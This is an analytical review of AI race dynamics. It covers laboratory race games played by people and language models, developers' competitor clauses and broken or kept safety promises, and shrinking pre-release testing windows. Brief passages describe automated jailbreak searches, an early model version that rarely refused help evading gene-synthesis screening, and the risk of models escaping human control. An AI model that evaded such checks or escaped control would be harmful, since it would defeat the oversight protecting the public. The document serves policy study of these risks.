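The clearest pattern is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on the opponent's last choice is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who chose Safe in the last round, this would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 per cent. Leaving out the player's first choice of the game gives a coefficient of 0.640 (p = 0.001). But in the type of regression that the researchers had registered, which gives each pair its own average level of Unsafe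 play, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the chance in the same example rises only to 57 per cent. That adjustment may be too strict, because it removes part of the resemblance between paired players, and strangers paired at random have little reason to resemble each other except that they respond to each other.

The evidence is much weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. In the fullest regression, each step of lead lowers the tendency to choose Unsafe, with a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048). The coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113) when the first choice of the game is excluded, and −0.286 (p = 0.064) in the registered type of regression. These coefficients apply only to pairs in which both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients for the other cases gives different results. The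 table shows the chance of choosing Unsafe for a player who would choose it half the time when level with the rival.

| Choices in the previous round | One step behind | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 46% | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | 45% | 55% |

Among players who have already chosen Unsafe, those who are ahead are more likely to choose it again. In the simpler regressions that average over all four cases, the coefficient on the lead is slightly positive, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The data therefore support at most the narrow claim that players who have been playing safely are more likely to switch to Unsafe if they fall behind.

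Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, though this effect is not significant at the 5% level in the fullest regression (coefficient 0.217, p below 0.1). Together, these patterns explain little of what players did. The fullest regression has a pseudo-R² of 0.04, and even 0.2 to 0.4 counts as an excellent fit on this measure.

Fernández Domingos and Han report that their simulation matches the observed pattern once they allow for more noise. But in the best-fitting version, a player who compares its strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches only 62 per cent of the time. A model whose players respond so weakly to payoffs will fit almost any behaviour near 50 per cent, so the match is weak evidence about the players' incentives.

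The experiment also did not vary the competition. Every player had one rival and the same prize, and only the risk changed. The recommendation that policy should reduce competitive pressure may be right, but testing it would require some players to compete for a smaller prize or play without a rival.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants. The team included both of the original researchers. The share of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds differed greatly between models.

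| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

Copies of the same model played much more alike than different people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven typical sequences of moves. The people's games included all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

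A model can match people's average rate of Unsafe choices but respond to different things. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its opponent's last move carried only 7 per cent of the weight in a statistical model that predicted its choices, compared with 48 per cent for people. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe less often than people did, but its opponent's last move carried a similar weight (51 per cent). The level of risk affected some models' choices far more than it affected people's. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and chose it 54 per cent of the time when the maximum was 90 per cent.

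It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers put 685 test questions to another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Showing it the immediate consequences of each choice raised its share of Unsafe play from 52 to 61 per cent, although the rules were the same. The human players had to pass a comprehension test before they could start.

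Wording had an even larger effect. Each model could receive a short description of its company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, average Unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 per cent whichever gamble they had picked beforehand.

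This makes simulated players poor evidence about companies. An analyst who tells a model to act as an ambitious chief executive and then watches it race is mostly measuring the effect of that instruction. Pham and colleagues say that the models cannot replace human participants and that the game leaves out most of what surrounds a real developer, including regulation and harm to the public. The models are still useful for trying out an experiment cheaply before paying people to play, for instance to check whether a change of wording alters the result. They would be direct evidence about a company only if the company let such a model make its decisions.

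The follow-up also tested races with three, four and five models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither pattern fits the prediction of most theoretical race models that haste increases steadily with the number of rivals. However, adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more rivals.

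In these larger races, GPT-5-nano with no description of its executive chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. With a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, to 50 per cent when last and 63 per cent when leading. This is probably because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so in a group that often chooses Unsafe, the leaders are mostly players who were already inclined to choose it. The same effect could explain why people who have already chosen Unsafe are more likely to choose it again when they are ahead.

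### Earlier races and tournaments

Economists have long run races in the laboratory, mostly to test theories about patents. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) found only limited support for a 1987 model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, in which companies pass through several stages and adjust their spending as the gap between them changes. As the model predicted, tied players invested more as they neared the end. But leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

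Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found behaviour closer to the theory. Ninety-four people in Montreal competed in 470 races to be the first to collect 16 points of knowledge. In each round a player could buy zero, one or two points, and two points cost four times as much as one. If both players invested, each gained an extra point from the other's work. Players invested most when they were level, at about 1.7 points a round, while leaders invested about 1.5 and followers about 0.9. People who started ahead won roughly 95 per cent of the time.

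This need not contradict the idea that a company that falls behind becomes reckless. In a patent race, effort costs money, so a follower who expects to lose saves by spending less. In the AI race game, the faster option also pays better in every round, and a player who finishes second suffers no setback, so a player who is behind risks nothing by rushing unless they catch up. A real developer that falls behind might give up on the frontier, or it might cut the safety work that slows it down. The patent experiments suggest that giving up becomes more likely when catching up is expensive.

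Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo in which players could cooperate on research. Players were more likely to cooperate when they started level, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This fits the race models in which restraint is hardest to sustain near the end.

Tournament experiments isolate the decision to gamble. Suppose a player is 2 points behind with one round left. A safe move adds 5 points, and a risky one adds either 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the leader plays safe, the follower loses by also playing safe but wins half the time by taking the risk, even though both moves add 5 points on average. In their review of this research, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take greater risks when their chance of winning is low, when risk improves their position relative to others, and when the winner takes more of the prize.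 The effect also varies with the rules, the player's gender and whether the player has won or lost before. These experiments are better evidence than the AI race game for a link between a large prize and risk-taking, because researchers varied the competition in some of them.

### Intelligence Rising

Experiments like these leave out governments, negotiation and deception. Intelligence Rising, a board game that academics have been developing since 2019, includes all three. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams usually play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. Players of the online version tend to lose interest or get distracted by email.

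The game's creators reported in 2024 that a race between the companies generally emerges, "with firms emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". In some games, governments that think they are losing take military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators, told Axios that the race depends heavily on who is in power in the United States.

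The gap between what players tell governments and what they do inside their companies is what we would expect of cheap talk in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is weak evidence of how real companies behave. It comes from three senior facilitators, who described in a structured exercise what they had learned from 43 games, so words like "generally" and "often" reflect their judgement. The game is also about a race, so players may race because they think that is the point, and they don't lose money or a job by neglecting safety in a board game. A stronger test would record how much each team spends on safety every turn and give half the groups a way to inspect their rivals.

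Recruiting real decision-makers would also help, and other exercises show that this is possible. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis. Their roles were close to their own work, but they managed the crisis together rather than racing one another.

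### From players to companies

People ignored the difference between a 60 and a 90 per cent risk, and this is the finding least likely to carry over to companies. At 90 per cent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 14 pence each from the race, compared with £1.18 if both had always chosen Safe. Someone with two minutes to decide and about a pound at stake may not bother to work this out, but a board has advisers who will, and it stands to lose the company. However, the players knew the exact odds of a setback, whereas a developer has to estimate them and may prefer a low estimate.

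Investors could push a company toward risk or toward caution. An investor with money in many start-ups can let one of them gamble, because it can lose only what it put in. A laggard that will run out of funding unless it catches up has even more reason to gamble than a player in the experiment, who kept the points from each round even after losing the race. But a large company with other profitable products has more to protect. A chief executive, unlike a player, cannot simply choose Unsafe, because engineers have to skip the tests, and some may object, resign or tell the press. Players in these experiments decided alone and answered to nobody else.

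Of these findings, copying is the most likely to carry over to developers. Experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas have often found it too, and players can do it without calculation as long as they can see what the other has done. The players here saw every choice their rival made, but a developer who sees a competitor's release dates and prices immediately may never learn which tests the competitor skipped. If developers copy one another as these players did, they should match a rival's faster releases sooner than its hidden cuts to safety work.

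## Company promises compared with company conduct

The players in the AI race game copied their rivals without any agreement to do so. Several AI developers have reserved the right to do the same in their safety frameworks. These are voluntary policies that list the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve frameworks, of which nine set conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development. A developer that stops during a race can lose ground to its rivals, so it may have an incentive to break these promises. Each version of a framework is dated, so we can check whether a developer changed a promise before it had to act on it.

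### Clauses about competitors

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues studied such clauses for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025). They found that at least six of thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to rivals' models, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The first three changed their wording over time.

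| Date | Developer | When it may relax its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | If a rival passes one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. |
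| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of its own protocols "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones. |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | No change from 2024. |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | The February sentence is gone. Security may still be lower for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. |

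The first frameworks of OpenAI (2023) and Google DeepMind (2024) had no such clause. Meta's framework has one, but it is easy to miss. The framework treats a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model", so a model might not qualify once a rival offers the same ability. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools already available.

The race models imply that developers should want more freedom to relax their safeguards as rivals catch up. Three of the four changes in the table fit this. In the fourth, Google DeepMind deleted its broadest sentence allowing such relaxation in September 2025, though competition had not obviously eased.

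OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival's are weaker, but they must stay stronger than the rival's. If every developer had the same rule, none could be the first to weaken its safeguards. But if a single developer without the rule weakened its own, all the others could lower theirs to just above that level. Anthropic's 2024 clause did not require its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's.

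### Where the justification can fail

Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses by arguing that one developer's safeguards achieve little if the same danger exists elsewhere. For example, a terrorist who can't get help from one model can use another. None of the frameworks mentions the disadvantage of being stricter than a competitor, though Williams and colleagues think companies may worry about this too.

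To use the argument honestly, a developer must show, among other things, that the rival's model really is as dangerous as its own. This is difficult because developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Judging a rival's model from a press release is even harder, because the rival may exaggerate what the model can do.

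The developer must also show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and testing a model from outside may not reveal what its maker did before release. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work.

Finally, a developer can justify lowering its safeguards to match a rival's only if doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the total danger. For weapons, this holds only if attackers know about the rival's less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both models together. For accidents, the argument usually fails because the harm grows with the number of people using unprotected models. Suppose two developers each have 100 million users, and a model without a certain safeguard seriously harms one user in a million. If only one developer lacks the safeguard, 100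 people are harmed. If the other drops it too, 200 are. The argument is weakest for models that might escape human control. If each unsafe model has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent with two such models and nearly 6 per cent with six.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If six developers in turn each accept a 5 per cent increase in the total risk because it seems small, the risk ends up 34 per cent higher. European transport regulators instead require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

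The scope of a clause can help show whether it comes from reasoning about risk or from commercial pressure, which is hard to tell from its wording. A developer concerned only with risk would limit the clause to safeguards that become pointless when a rival lacks them. Google DeepMind's remaining clause on security comes close to this, because protecting a model from thieves achieves little if they can get an equally capable one elsewhere. OpenAI's clause applies to every category of danger it tracks, which METR lists as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A second unsafe self-improving model would add to the danger, so reasoning about risk doesn't fully explain the clause's breadth, though careless drafting might.

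Some commercial incentives discourage companies from using these clauses. A company that recognizes a danger, adds a safeguard and later removes it will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this promise in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

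Anthropic (2026) explained in its own announcement that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the federal government had done little about AI safety, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The think tank RAND had concluded that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

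People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the competitor clause had been in a footnote, so the promise to pause had always been conditional. But Anthropic had let people believe it was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as lapsing whenever others did not delay.

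The rewrite also changed what Anthropic does when it lacks information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December 2026, separates the measures the company will take whatever others do from recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development and release, if necessary, when it has a clear lead or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe. The table leaves out the case of a clear lead.

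| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Policy of 2024 and 2025 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Their safeguards are strong | Keep its own strong | Match theirs, delaying if necessary |
| Their safeguards are weak | May lower its own | Carry out only its own plans |
| It cannot tell | Keep its own strong | Carry out only its own plans |

The last row may be the usual case, since Anthropic says that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether its conditions apply. In a stag hunt, two developers that could not observe each other would both stay careful under the old policy. Under the new policy, both would go ahead, even though each would be willing to match the other's caution.

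That comparison assumes that Anthropic would have kept the old promise, which Williams and Freund already doubted. A developer can avoid the penalty for breaking a promise by revising it first. In the two-developer game, a penalty of 1.5 for breaking a promise was enough to keep a developer careful if its rival was careful too. If a developer loses only 0.3 in trust by revising the promise beforehand, rushing alone yields 3.7, compared with 3 for being careful, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Anthropic's board can approve changes to the policy after consulting a trust that helps govern the company, and must publish them by the date they take effect. These rules make revisions visible but do not penalize them heavily.

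The rewrite made Anthropic more willing to declare that it had crossed a high threshold, as its incentives would predict. Under the old policy, such a declaration could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, and the new policy demands less. On November 10, 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The declaration appeared in a filing for the company's stock market listing, where misleading investors carries legal penalties, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal since February, so the weaker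 requirements are only part of the explanation.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic commits to doing ambitious security research, monitoring all its critical AI development, systematically testing its models' behaviour, and publishing reports with outside review. It is required to pause only if one of the two conditions for delay applies, and the first is hard to meet when several rivals are close behind.

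Other statements also suggested that Anthropic would not slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October prospectus that it would admit outside evaluators on its own but would limit the pace of development only if the whole industry did. Yet Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company said on November 30 it had paused the general release of new advanced models. The policy allowed this, since an April revision had made clear that Anthropic might pause even when the policy's conditions did not apply. But anyone who had relied on the company's binding promises would have expected less caution than it showed.

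### Sixteen companies and their White House promises

The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 are easier to compare across companies than safety frameworks, which differ too much for a simple count of kept promises. All the companies made essentially the same eight commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 specific promises and checks each company against each promise, for a total of 480 judgements.

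A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, while Apple scored lowest, at 13. The commitment with the lowest average was protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Its average was 17 or 23 per cent, depending on whether Palantir gets 0, as in the paper's text, or 100, as in its table of scores. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws had the next lowest average, at 34 per cent. Marking AI-generated audio and images had the highest, at 92 per cent, but that figure is misleading because half the companies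 made no such models and got the points automatically.

If incentives matter, companies should keep promises less often when keeping them is more burdensome. Wang and colleagues did not estimate this burden, but some of their 30 items are similar enough to compare.

| Promise | Companies with evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
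| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Have outsiders test models for dangers | 8 |
| Test models for dangers internally | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Cover all the listed dangers when testing | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only five published safety evaluations, which may reveal problems. Every company joined a forum, but far fewer showed that they had shared sensitive information. Both differences fit the prediction based on the companies' incentives.

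Other results don't match what the companies' incentives would predict. No company scored the point for helping citizens understand AI, though this should cost little. Paying outsiders to report flaws also costs a large company little, and the company has good reason to advertise the reward, but eight of the sixteen showed no evidence of doing so. Outside testing was slightly more common than internal testing, though it exposes a company to more embarrassment.

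The low score for protecting model weights is weak evidence too. Companies may score low because security is expensive, but they also have good reasons not to describe it in public, and the study gives no credit for undisclosed measures. It measures whether companies proved that they kept their promises, though they had mostly not promised to provide proof. It also cannot show how many of the kept promises were to do things the companies would have done anyway.

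Companies close to the frontier scored better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. A simple race model would predict the opposite, because the six include the companies under the most pressure to hurry. But they also receive the most public attention and can afford more staff, and the White House wrote the promises with companies like them in mind.

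### Promises and outcomes

Promises about a specific future choice are a more direct test. The table lists seven, beginning with OpenAI's 2018 charter and what former employee Shaya Zarkesh describes as an early aim at Anthropic. The third column shows what the models predict, worked out in hindsight because nobody published such forecasts when the companies made the promises.

| Date | Promise or stated aim | What the payoffs predict | What happened |
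|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-minded rival that is close to AGI, and help it instead. | It will not give up the prize. | OpenAI still competes. It decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. |
| Early years | Anthropic will stay near the frontier without speeding it up. | It will move to the front as a lead becomes more valuable. | It now competes for the lead. |
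| 2023 | Anthropic will pause training if its safeguards fall behind. | It will change the promise before a pause becomes costly. | It withdrew the promise in February 2026. |
| 2023 | Anthropic will add stronger safeguards once a model could help to make biological weapons. | It will do so if the safeguards are affordable. | It added them in May 2025, before it was sure that they were necessary. |
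| April 2025 | OpenAI will require safeguards even during development if a model reaches its "Critical" level. | It will avoid the label or use its competitor clause. | It applied the label to Astra in September 2026 and required stronger safeguards. |
| February 2026 | Anthropic will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. | It will do so, because the reports are fairly cheap. | It published reports in February and August 2026. |
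| February 2026 | By January 2027, Anthropic will find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. | It will do so, because the work also improves its product. | It declared the goal met in October 2026. |

The last two promises do little to show whether a company's statements or its incentives better predict its conduct, because in both cases the statements and incentives favored the same outcome. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August as planned. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the early success in finding weaknesses, though the company judged this itself. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of reaching that goal when it set it.

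Anthropic kept its promise on biological weapons safeguards, although they include a classifier that adds about 5 per cent to the cost of running its models. Anthropic calls this cost reasonable and says the policy made it develop better safeguards. A company that would have done the same without a policy might also say this, but Anthropic added the safeguards before the tests were conclusive, which was more than a narrow reading of the promise required.

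OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest case against a forecast based on competition alone. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the model might be able to carry out very dangerous cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and that this hurt its competitive position. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework at the time and that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent extra computing power.

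The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had also changed OpenAI's incentives by making another accident look more likely and more damaging to the company. A forecast that included this risk might have predicted the extra monitoring.

In three cases with reasonably clear outcomes, a company's promise and its payoffs predicted different conduct. The payoffs were the better predictor for Anthropic's early aim and its promise to pause, while the promise was the better predictor for Astra. OpenAI's charter is not among the three because its condition may never have been met. Three cases are too few to show which predicts better in general, but they suggest that a promise is a poor guide when the company can revise it long before it has to act on it. OpenAI had less time to revise its promise about Astra because the evidence and the need to act came within weeks of each other.

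In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that keeping such promises can benefit a company. Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic. He says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, safety work has a benefit that the simplest race models leave out. Recruits can respond only to practices they know about, so this benefit should do more to sustain published policies and outside evaluations than to sustain tests that nobody outside hears about. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check how much.

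### Which promises people hear about

Any list of kept and broken promises depends on which ones its compiler hears about. Suppose companies make 40 promises, keep 30 and break 10. If journalists cover eight of the broken promises and three of the kept ones, readers will hear of 11 promises and think that companies break 73 per cent of them, when the true figure is 25 per cent. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause made headlines in the technology press, but few people read the page on its website that records its completed goals.

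Company documents have the opposite bias. Companies choose what to promise, tend to promise what they already intend to do, and publicise their successes. Some alleged failures are also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Wang and colleagues avoided the first problem by scoring every promise in one document, including the dull ones. An analyst could do the same with Anthropic's list of safety goals: copy it on a fixed date, write down which goals the company's incentives should lead it to drop, and check all of them a year later. Goals that Anthropic modifies during the year would have to count as a separate outcome, because if they counted as kept, a company could get a perfect record by rewriting promises before breaking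 them.

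## Testing time and release dates

The race models predict that competition does the most harm to safety work that delays a release and that customers never notice. Outside testing before release fits both descriptions. If the race models are right, outside evaluators should get less time with an AI system before its release as the developer's rivals get closer.

### The documented windows

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have made public. Chen had Claude Opus 4.6 do the research, then spot-checked and corrected it. The table gives most of Chen's entries. Its last row comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, which tests whether AI could help people make biological weapons.

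| Model and release date | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months, judging from the dates of the whole exercise |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
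| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
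| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days from first access to final report |

Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most kinds of serious risk and most test methods. GPT-5 is the only model since o1-preview that may have met this standard. METR received access 20 weekdays before the release but delivered preliminary results after 17, and it is unclear whether it kept access until the release. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 19 days, 15 of them weekdays.

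Testing time appears to have fallen from months to days since GPT-4, but the figures may not be comparable. The two oldest entries describe long exercises in which experts tried a series of unfinished versions, and nobody has published how long each expert had access. The apparent fall fits the forecast that competition shortens testing, since OpenAI had no close rival when it released GPT-4. But GPT-4 was also a bigger step into the unknown than most of its successors, which is a reason to test it for longer regardless of competition.

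If the analyst starts with o1-preview instead, there is no clear trend. The fairest comparison uses the same tester and the same developer. METR's testing windows for OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks within a year, then fell to two weeks. The UK institute's windows for Anthropic's models rose from less than a week to eight days, then fell to three working days. SecureBio's time with OpenAI's models more than doubled between April and November 2026. Competition was close throughout this period, so the simplest version of the forecast can't explain why some windows grew. It better explains the short window for Claude Opus 4.6, but a single short window could have many causes.

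### Why a trend is hard to prove

The length of most testing periods has not been published. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards, but not how long METR had to use it. The UK institute published its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) two weeks after the newer model's release, but that doesn't show when the tests took place. Chen lists only one Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose testers had "a number of weeks" in early 2024.

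The missing cases could bias the record in either direction. Developers are more likely to publish testing windows that make them look careful, while frustrated evaluators have more reason to publish short ones. Some models may have had no window. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without a system card and apparently without safety tests, though it published a card for the weaker GPT-5.4 Thinking. A table of testing windows therefore omits the strongest model in that family, for which the window matters most. According to a later correction to the post, OpenAI's Pro models had lacked system cards since at least o3-pro, so this practice did not begin with the competition of 2026.

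In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had received before a release. One answer was more than three weeks, and another was more than two weeks. An entry in the institute's November 2025 edition gives between two and three weeks. Because the question covers only the longest access, a developer can truthfully report three weeks for one tester even if the others had three days.

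A published testing window may be ambiguous. OpenAI and METR report windows for the same test of o3 that differ by almost a week, which is as large as many of the differences in the table. Testers may also spend part of the window on earlier versions of the model than the one the public gets. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and updated versions on November 6, and had only six weekdays with the updated versions before it delivered its final report.

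Those updates show that a longer window can give testers time to check fixes as well as find problems. SecureBio found that an early version with its screening software switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request, and SecureBio could confirm the fix before release. In three days, it might have found the problem but could hardly have checked the fix.

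A shorter testing window needn't mean a weaker test, because a tester that already has its software and questions from the previous model can do in one week what first took three. Developers also release more often than they used to. If a developer switches from one model a year with 20 days of testing to four smaller releases with eight days each, the average window falls by 60 per cent, but total testing time rises from 20 days to 32. Whether the public is safer depends on how much each release differs from the last. To isolate the effect of competition, an analyst would have to compare windows for similarly novel models from the same developer, before and after its lead over competitors changed.

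### The report about OpenAI

Some of the best-known evidence that testing has become shorter comes from people involved in it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, and they described the new tests as less thorough. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

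OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests. This is plausible for some tests. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably get a model to ignore its safety training. The figure is in hours of Nvidia's older A100 chip, and 10,000 of those chips could do the work in about three days. But a person who has to work out what a skilled attacker could do with a new model can't be sped up in the same way, and OpenAI itself made the judgment that nothing important had been lost.

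METR had between 15 days and three weeks to test o3, more than twice as long as it had for o1-preview or GPT-4.5. Other testers may have had much less time, so the newspaper's sources could still be right about their own experience. But the newspaper compared the longest known testing period, for GPT-4, with the time some testers had for a later model.

An earlier Windows Central article, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, gave a similar impression of GPT-4o's testing. It said that OpenAI planned the launch party before running the safety tests. Yet outside experts had been testing versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months. Both accounts can be true, because the experts started with earlier versions and OpenAI had to finish its last tests before a launch date it had already chosen. A long total testing period can hide how little time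 a fixed launch date leaves for the final tests.

### Limits that rivals do not cause

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints from evaluators about the industry as a whole. Some said they were getting far less time, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and quickly reached its usage limit. They also complained about the cost of computing power. Some of these problems result from competition, but others would exist even if there were only one developer.

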